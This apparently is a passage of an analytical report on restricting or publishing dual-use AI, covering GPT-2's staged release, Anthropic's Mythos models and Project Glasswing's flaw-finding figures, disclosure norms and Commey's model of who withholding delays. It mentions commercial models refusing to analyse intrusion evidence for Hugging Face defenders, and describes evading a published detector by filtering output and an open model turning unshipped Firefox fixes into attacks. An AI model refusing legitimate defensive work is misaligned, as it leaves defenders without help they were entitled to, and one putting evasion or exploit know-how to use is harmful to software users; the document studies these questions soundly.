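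The two-product arrangement lasted, apart from an interruption when the US government ordered both models suspended. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which had three tiers of access and accepted applications from security teams. By 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, life scientists could also apply for access, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

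By then the restriction applied to more than a single exceptional model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from the company's ordinary range, scored 67.6% on one hacking test with its safeguards off, above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1. The verification programme therefore also covered Opus and the smaller Sonnet. Anthropic was vetting people for permission to use certain abilities, whichever model had them.

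### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic published early results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those it rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed that only 1,094 were serious.

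Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs, but admitted it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

The gap between findings and fixes widened over the following months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings in early September, of which maintainers had fixed 202. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 and 217, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

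These figures make the project look worse than it was. Most of the findings had not yet reached the public ledger, but even among the 7,349 that had, maintainers had fixed only about 3%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified, noting that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone outnumber all those in the ledger. Companies whose paid engineers control their own code can evidently act on the model's findings far faster than volunteers can.

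VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and knew of only two of those flaws that attackers had exploited. VulnCheck counts the low number against the project, as a sign that the flaws didn't matter much. The number could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers noticed them. The absence of observed misuse of GPT-2 was just as hard to interpret.

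Mozilla could have found the same flaws with a public model, so even its success does not prove that the restriction was necessary. The restriction helped only to the extent that defenders fixed flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the announcement | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Unknown flaws in real software, some of which maintainers had already confirmed and repaired |
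| What the company withheld | Weights of the three larger versions, training data, training code | All public use of the model, and details of unrepaired flaws |
| Who got access | Four research groups, to study the model's risks | About 50 organisations, later about 200, to secure software |
| What ended the restriction | Little sign of misuse and the arrival of rival models, after nine months | New safeguards, after nine weeks, for the public version only |

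Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI that its model could be used to do harm. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote plausible text, but the harm depended on whether readers would believe the text and whether propagandists would bother to use the model. An attack that takes control of a computer works without persuading anyone. Neither company had evidence that anyone had used its model to do harm.

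OpenAI broke with its field's expectation that researchers would give their work away. Anthropic normally sold access to its models and kept the weights, so in April 2026 it departed only from its habit of selling to everyone. Even after the restriction ended, the public received less of Fable than it had eventually received of GPT-2, because nobody outside Anthropic could examine Fable's weights or run the model on their own computer.

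Limited access has a safety advantage because the developer can still restrict use after release. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after November 2019, however badly things had gone. Anthropic could tighten Fable's safeguards or close accounts whenever it learned of a problem. It could therefore justify releasing the model on weaker evidence of harmlessness than OpenAI needed, provided it monitored use closely enough to notice misuse.

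### Taking the company's word for it

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Hugh Zhang had made much the same complaint about GPT-2.

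Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers find it. It tried to make its claims checkable later by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by April. Readers still can't check whether the flaw is real until Anthropic reveals it, and by November it had made public fewer than a fifth of its open-source findings.

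Results from outside testers are a better answer to Schneier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model that could complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models were as good. Mozilla's results support the same conclusion. But Anthropic decided who could run such tests while the model was restricted, and Fable's release did not help sceptics much, because its safeguards blocked the abilities in dispute.

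Researchers have proposed ways to open closed models to more scrutiny. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, suggest giving outside researchers the least access their study requires. Shevlane describes how researchers could send a developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, which the developer would run before returning the results. Outsiders would learn more from either approach than from a company's own report, and the weights would stay unreleased. Both approaches would still need the company's cooperation, or a law that required it.

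### Defenders who were not invited

Glasswing's first members included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the newest ones. OpenAI was running its own trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies were helping to decide which defenders got the best tools. A small security firm without access would have to compete with rivals that had it.

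The main reply is that most people depend on software they did not write. A hospital without Mythos still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, as long as it installs the update. If Anthropic could safely give only a few organisations access, it made sense to start with those whose code runs on the most machines.

In August Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5's capabilities to more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting someone converse with the model, because an attacker can try to steer it. A customer who receives only a finished result, such as a suggested repair, has far less opportunity to do so. Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code in this way, and security companies could build it into their products.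 Anthropic also set aside $35 million of free use for organisations that help secure open-source software.

In October, Anthropic added a free scanner for open-source projects. The scanner sends maintainers reports with proposed repairs (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). VulnCheck complained that this left the maintainers to check whether the flaws were real. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe security flaws.

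Careful checking takes a lot of work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings were reduced to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Volunteers who cannot keep up with the reports they already have would gain little from direct access to Mythos. The objection that Anthropic left out small defenders is stronger for security firms and researchers, who had the time and skill to use the model but had to wait for permission.

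## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

People can agree about what GPT-2 or Claude Mythos Preview could do and still disagree about whether its maker should have published it. Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledged that some researchers value openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction, but they suspected that most of the disagreement came from more specific beliefs of three kinds.

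People disagree about the risks of openness, which makes misuse easier, and of secrecy, which can leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control of AI. They also disagree about whether restriction works. Someone who expects a rival to release the same thing soon will see little point in waiting, but someone who thinks defenders could use the time will see more. Finally, they disagree about how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. If such systems are coming soon, the field may want publication rules before it has much to withhold.

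In the GPT-2 dispute, Anima Anandkumar thought serious risks were far off, the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared concentrated power, and OpenAI wanted the field to practise. Evidence can support or undermine the beliefs behind these positions, but not a commitment to openness for its own sake. Much of the dispute about risks, and about whether restriction works, depends on whether a publication helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps those trying to stop them.

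### What both sides borrowed from computer security

Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker before anyone else. The maker writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the mistake, and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes a description of the flaw. If the maker does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway after an agreed period, which gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

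Specialists call this coordinated or responsible disclosure. AI companies now practise it too. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's rules for flaws its models find.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, both sides of the GPT-2 dispute took their ideas from the way security researchers disclose flaws. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Rowan Zellers gave two reasons for releasing Grover that security researchers had given for years: attackers could build their own version, and defenders needed one to study. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy, used OpenAI's comparison to criticize it. He pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting many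 months.

A company can repair a flaw in its browser, but nobody could do the same for people's habit of believing well-written text, so OpenAI had nobody to notify and no obvious deadline to set for a fix. The closest thing it had to a patch was its detector for generated text, which misclassified one passage in twenty even under good conditions.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers should stop borrowing conclusions from computer security and instead ask which features of a field make publication help defenders. They considered only deliberate misuse, not accidents. They also left out the benefits of publishing for science and the economy, so a laboratory could conclude that a paper would help attackers more than defenders and still be right to publish it.

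Their first factor is what people would know anyway. Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have discovered the result themselves or obtained it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to judge this by considering the whole population of wrongdoers, most of whom have much less money and skill than the most capable attackers. People who said that any government could train its own GPT-2 were thinking of the most capable. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few can come up with the original idea.

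Defenders may not need the publication either. Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on stopping misuse of its site, so it might well have worked out a new idea on its own. A warning is redundant when everybody already worries about a technology's one obvious misuse, but it is much more useful when a researcher has found one of a system's many hidden weaknesses.

The effect of publication also depends on whether people can use what they read. An attacker has to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else it requires. A finished program may require nothing else, while a method of enriching uranium may require a large industrial plant. Some defensive knowledge is easy to use for attack, since people can use a description of a detector to avoid it. Offensive knowledge can be much harder to use for defence, as with the design of a uranium centrifuge, which does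 not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Defenders may understand an attack perfectly and still be unable to stop it. There is still no vaccine for HIV. The owners of an oil plant cannot simply block a drone's path, because it can approach from almost any direction and hit the plant at many points. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask how many more people would start looking for a defence after publication, whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental, and whether defenders can detect the attack and then stop it.

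The last factor is how hard it is to spread a defence. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand, in buildings all over the world, with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. In computer security, publishing such a weakness would have been normal, because a company can often repair software on millions of machines by sending out an update.

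### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from a publication are those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Publication helps people who can use a result but could not have produced it themselves. Who they are depends on what the laboratory publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, publishing it helps nearly everyone able to apply it, including strong research groups. If a program needs no skill to run, publishing it helps even amateurs. Different parts of one release can help different people. A new scientific idea mainly helps capable groups that had not thought of it. Code helps less capable groups, because strong programmers can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford the training.

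Withholding the weights of GPT-2 while publishing the paper kept the model from people with some skill and little money, but did much less to hinder a government. Max Weiss, who sent machine-written comments to a US government website, was a good example of the first group. He had not built a language model, but could fine-tune one with free code.

Some security officials worry most about the people in the zone. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development was "the growing accessibility of potent cyber capabilities to new actors".

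### A cloned voice and a browser flaw

In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe use this case to show why AI misuse can be hard to defend against. Their framework gives very different answers for a laboratory deciding whether to publish a program that can copy anyone's voice and a security researcher deciding whether to publish a flaw in a web browser after telling its maker.

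| Question | Voice-copying program | Browser flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Few fraudsters could invent it, though some might buy a similar one | Quite possibly, because skilled attackers search for flaws too |
| Could attackers use it? | Almost anyone could use a finished program, but few could use a paper | People with some programming skill, or anyone if attack code is available |
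| Would defenders have it anyway? | Large technology companies might, and news of the fraud has already raised the alarm | Probably not, or the maker would have repaired the flaw |
| Could defenders use it? | People who build detectors could, but the employee answering the telephone could not | The browser's maker could use it at once |
| Who would look for a defence? | Some researchers, banks and telephone companies, none of them clearly responsible | The maker, whose product is at fault |
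| Is there a good defence? | Only partial ones, such as detectors and extra checks | A patch that removes the flaw |
| What would it cost to spread? | Many firms and families would have to change their habits | Very little, since the browser can update itself |

Recognising people by their voices is useful nearly all the time, so nobody wants to remove that ability as if it were a software flaw. A detector for faked voices would need access to people's calls and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag a genuine caller as a fake.

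Some victims have a cheaper defence. A company can refuse to pay based only on a telephone call, and have its staff ring back on a number they already know. This works however good the fake is. The rule is easier to establish in a finance department than among grandparents, who may get a call from a frightened "grandchild" and have no procedure to follow.

The answers also depend on the form of publication. A technical paper would help people build detectors and be of little immediate use to most fraudsters. Fraudsters could use a free app immediately, and it would help detector builders less if they already had the paper.

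Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the effect of publishing AI research on security would be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which take longer to fix than code. Their conclusion is a reasonable presumption, but they supported it with examples rather than a count of cases.

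### What Grover's detector needed

Grover is a good test of this argument because Zellers and colleagues published the generator to help defenders. Its detector was 92% accurate on text Grover had written, far better than any rival detector.

If Grover, like GPT-2, chooses from all possible next words, it occasionally picks a strange one, and over a long article the text drifts away from what a person would write. Its makers therefore had it ignore the least likely words. But people sometimes use unlikely words, so their complete absence is a clue that a machine wrote the text.

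Suppose Grover never picks from a set of unlikely words that together have a 4% probability at each step, and that a person would pick one of them 4% of the time. The chance that a person writes 100 words without using any is 0.96 to the power of 100, or less than 2%. Over 20 words, it is 44%. The absence of unlikely words is therefore a stronger clue in longer texts, which helps explain why detectors do better on articles than on short posts. To use this clue, a detector must also identify which words the generator would have given a low probability. Grover's detector was probably the best at this because it was a version of the same model.

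The detector reached 92% accuracy when it had 5,000 articles from the generator it was meant to detect. A website facing a new propagandist might have only a few dozen. When the researchers gave a detector between 16 and 256 articles from the largest version of Grover, it did little better than guessing. Adding articles from the middle-sized version to bring the total to 5,000 raised accuracy to about 78%.

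This is direct evidence that publishing a generator can help defenders, even when attackers have a stronger one. It supports releasing a smaller version at least as well as it supports releasing the largest. However, 78% is far below the accuracy OpenAI thought a website would need. Zellers reported in The Gradient, though, that Grover identified GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any, so a published model can sometimes help detect text from other models.

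Attackers can test their text against a published detector, as OpenAI had acknowledged about its own. If the detector catches 92% of machine-written articles, an attacker will need about a dozen attempts on average to get one through, at very little cost. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Grover's makers tried filtering its output this way and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many examples of them. They compare this retraining to a vaccine and cite the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Withholding a detector would have been difficult with Grover, however, because anyone with the generator's weights could train one from them.

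The evidence on filtering, which means selecting from a large number of generated texts, is mixed. Zellers and colleagues write that it did not work well for very long texts. Propagandists may therefore find it more useful for comments and social media posts, which are already harder to detect.

Even a perfect detector would only identify machine-written text, which need not be false. News sites in Grover's training data were already publishing routine articles that software had written from templates. As more honest writers use AI, machine authorship becomes a weaker reason to distrust a text. On balance, Grover's results support Shevlane and Dafoe. Publication gave defenders real but partial help, which depended on a supply of fresh examples and was of little use to a reader who met a fake story on a site without a detector.

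### When AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

The case for publication should be stronger for AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch the flaws it finds. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

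Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, kept up with repairs. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 of Firefox's files with Claude, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings without checking each one first. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single version, Firefox 148. Shevlane and Dafoe expected software disclosure to work this way, with one responsible maker, paid engineers and an update that reaches users automatically.

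Open-source repairs have continued to lag. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%, according to the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

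These figures are fairer to the project than VulnCheck's count of 217 repairs. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the total of 629 includes repairs that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic.

People are the bottleneck in both checking possible flaws and fixing them. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for all of them. More than a quarter of the entries in the public ledger were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

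The large number of reports has begun to change coordinated disclosure. Since 26 October, the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because they were receiving so many. For those flaws, they have dropped the private stage that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute took as their model.

Maintainers seem able to act on AI findings when someone else has checked them carefully first. Cornelißen's own small project reported 120 AI-assisted findings to 15 open-source projects after verifying each one, and Cornelißen says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, though, and Cornelißen chose the projects.

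Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds on Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and stresses that a patch protects nobody until people have tested and installed it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks and ranks AI-assisted findings and passes them to the government and companies that need them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun work but had published no figures on how quickly anyone made repairs.

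Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders, for a reason that has little to do with publication. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, by the journalist Alexander Martin (2026), summarises his argument. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works and can try again when it fails. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad patch or rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

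The predicted increase in attacks had not appeared by September 2026. Software makers had released patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in observed cyberattacks. That is some evidence for the defenders, although attacks can go unnoticed for a long time and three months is a short period. Chismon's own agency is also more hopeful than his argument might suggest. It worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes how AI could make systems much harder to attack and greatly improve threat detection.

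Restrictions meant for attackers can also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the evidence from an intrusion at the company that July, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. One case does not show how often this happens, but Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether defenders can use a technology evidently applies to restricted models as well as published ones.

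The results from 2026 make the contrast between AI and software less sharp than it looked in 2020. Disclosing a software flaw favours defenders when someone can write a patch and get it installed. When a few volunteers face hundreds of reports, a flaw found by AI is more like the master-key problem, because the remedy exists but people cannot apply it fast enough. Publishing the details of every flaw after a fixed period would then give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws, though longer secrecy would help only if maintainers used the time to repair them.

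## Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get the same ability from a substitute, such as a rival's model, a copy rebuilt from the published paper, or stolen weights. If attackers can find a substitute quickly and defenders cannot, withholding may mainly delay the defenders.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent most of April and May 2019 in a university computer lab rebuilding GPT-2. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the project took 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800 in cloud services. He had never worked with this type of model before. Google provided the expensive part through a programme that gives researchers free computing, lending him about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. He had already put a smaller copy online, slightly larger than the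 version OpenAI released in May. In June, about 16 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he said he would release the 1.5-billion-parameter copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

The copy was poor. Leahy had trained it with the right number of parameters and enough computing power, but OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess some of the settings. When he tested the copy properly, with OpenAI's help, it scored 109.47 on one standard test of predicting words, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 8.63. In his *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that the copy was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

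He decided not to fix them or release the copy. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Leahy's essay about the decision, quotes his reasons. He was still unconvinced after an hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, though he still stood by most of his arguments for releasing GPT-2. He now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Leahy agreed with a commenter that the gesture was symbolic. It didn't keep a working GPT-2 from anyone, although someone might have used the copy to build a better one more quickly.

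A working copy appeared in late August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown University, had no experience of language modelling either. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and published the weights to show that the model was not. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019) valued the computing, which Google again provided free, at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would be much cheaper. On most of their tests, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

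Unlike Leahy, the Brown students could use the code for Grover, which another laboratory had published in June. They adapted it to train GPT-2, keeping most of its settings, and it largely made up for what OpenAI had withheld.

OpenAI released the largest weights 264 days after the announcement, but the Brown copy had been available for about ten weeks by then. People with the skill to run a large model from downloaded weights therefore waited a little over six months instead of nine. The two copies don't show that a spammer or a propagandist could have made one, because both projects depended on computing that Google gave to researchers. A criminal group would have had to pay for it or lie to get it. The copies do show that the knowledge required was a weak barrier. Three students with no background in the subject had produced one failed copy and one successful one, and the failure seemed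 fixable.

Rebuilding GPT-2 soon became very cheap. In 2024 Willison put the price of training a "GPT-2 class" model at $20, which is 2,500 times less than the Brown estimate. The comparison is loose, because he did not say which of GPT-2's four sizes he meant, and the smallest is much cheaper to train than the largest. Hardly anyone needs to pay even $20, since people can download far more capable models for free.

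### If someone else will publish anyway

The Brown students justified their release partly by arguing that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could rebuild GPT-2, so one more copy would make little difference. Laboratories often make the same argument before anyone else has published, because they expect a rival to publish soon.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to replace this argument with the question "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories can each build the same dangerous model, and all five would prefer that nobody release it. If each expects at least one of the others to publish, each has an excuse to publish first. All five then release the model, and their predictions come true because they acted on them. If they had asked what they wanted the whole field to do, all five would have held back.

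This works only if the others ask the same question. In 1939 Joliot's group in Paris did not, and Szilard's first pact collapsed. Even laboratories with good intentions may judge the danger differently, and a model gets released if just one of them is too optimistic. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* praises Leahy for avoiding it by announcing his plan, reading every reply and giving weight to other people's objections.

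Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the related argument that a publication adds little to what is already public. This exclusion is harder to accept, because laboratories cannot agree to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a prediction about what a rival will do can be self-fulfilling. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule also conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which OpenAI used when it released gpt-oss. A researcher who asks what the whole field should do could reasonably answer that everyone should withhold a dangerous model until an equivalent is freely available, and then release it. Under that policy, a laboratory may consider what others have published but not what they might publish.

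Whether withholding is worthwhile still depends heavily on the attackers' own chances of finding a substitute, and on how those compare with the defenders'.

### A model of who gets there first

Commey modelled this comparison mathematically in 2026. In the model, a laboratory is deciding whether to release the weights of an AI system that can be used for both attack and defence. Capable adversaries (state agencies and organised criminals) want the system, and so do scattered defenders, including software maintainers and small organisations that have to protect their own systems.

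If a laboratory withholds a model's weights, adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. They can develop their own model, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, wait for a foreign release, or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of one they can only query. Some of these routes are illegal, and defenders with little money often lack them. If adversaries are generally faster to find a substitute, withholding gives them, on average, a period when only they have the capability.

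Each group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ. If its chance of success in the coming week is the same however long it has been looking, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for separate routes add up. If an adversary's rate of 0.95 were split, hypothetically, into 0.40 for theft and 0.55 for all other routes, a laboratory that made theft impossible would lengthen the adversary's average wait from 1.05 years to 1.8.

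Immediate release gives the model to everybody, but it adds something only for those who would otherwise still be without it. If q is how useful the model is to a group, then the expected capability that release adds after t years is:

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so defenders wait 1.43 years on average. After one year of withholding, the adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. If both groups find the model equally useful, releasing it then adds an average of 0.39 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.50 to the defenders.

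Different inputs can reverse the result:

| Case, after one year | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Baseline rates, usefulness of 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
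| Adversaries are faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The second row uses the values Commey adopts for the full baseline, and the defenders' advantage nearly disappears. The third row could describe a field in which the main defenders are large technology companies with their own models and the attackers are isolated. Release would then add almost four times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

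Commey also compares the two groups' access over all future years, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, a group under restriction gets λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given it. At the baseline ρ of 0.35, that is 73% for the adversaries and 67% for the defenders, so withholding slightly favours the adversaries.

A third group, opportunists, matters more than this small difference suggests. Opportunists, such as a bored teenager or a petty fraudster, will misuse a model if it is free and easy to get, but won't steal weights or train a copy. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost the model's full value, close to 1 unit if it is as useful to them as to everyone else. For release to be right in the baseline case, the protection from the defenders' added 0.50 has to outweigh the harm from both the adversaries' 0.39 and the opportunists'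 share. The figures for added capability can't settle this, because they don't measure how much harm or protection each group produces with the same tool.

OpenAI's decision in 2019 fits this part of the model best, since it mainly delayed people who would never have built GPT-2 themselves.

### A head start for chosen defenders

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing roughly followed this approach, although Anthropic ended up selling a restricted version and did not release the weights. The head start helps only if defenders finish putting protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

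Commey writes the defenders' yearly rate of deployment as μ and the length of the window as τ. The chance that a typical defender is in time is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the defender's chance of beating the adversary if both have unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so deployment takes just under five months on average. With a one-year window, the chance of success is 0.72 × 0.97, or about 0.70. If the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversaries only three months (λ = 4), the chance falls to 0.11. A longer window hardly helps in that case, because even an unlimited one gives a chance of only one in nine.

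At the baseline, faster deployment also helps more than extra time. Extending the window from one year to forever raises the chance from 0.70 to 0.72, while doubling deployment speed raises it to 0.84. A company that wants credit for giving defenders time should therefore report how fast those defenders are installing repairs, as well as how many defenders it has admitted.

Slow installation also gives attackers an opening. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to examine security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox's source code is public, attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw before users have the update. Mozilla repairs flaws faster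 than most, so software with slower updates would presumably be exposed for longer.

### Each policy wins somewhere

To compare whole policies, Commey added estimates of the benefits of access, the harm from opportunists, and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. The four policies were permanent controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by open release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any safeguards. Capable adversaries can remove the safeguards, which still deter some opportunists but also hinder some legitimate work.

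In the model's baseline case, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years, followed closely by immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access was clearly worse than either, and release with minimal restrictions was worst. The best head start was close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading its length as a recommendation.

The baseline values are illustrative rather than estimated from data, so Commey reran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Release with safeguards won in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access, for example, won in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

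Controlled access won in 25.3% of cases when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest, as the argument about delay predicts. The harm done by opportunists made a bigger difference. Controlled access won in 2.5% of cases when they did little harm and in 38.2% when they did the most. People who argue that withholding is futile because governments and organised criminals will get the technology anyway are therefore leaving out opportunists, whose harm is one of the model's most important inputs.

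Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that nobody has measured. There is some evidence on most of them, but it's thin:

| Unmeasured quantity | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How long capable adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route | The lag between closed and open-weight models, which reflects public releases but not theft or secret development |
| How long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them | The hardware that developers recommend for particular open models |
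| How long it takes to get from access to tested and installed protection | Counts of patches for flaws that Anthropic reported, which do not show who installed them |
| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | Individual cases, such as fake sexual images made with open models |
| How much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and whether attack or protection is cheaper | Examples from a few software projects |
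| How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defence, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay in-house | Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion in July 2026 |

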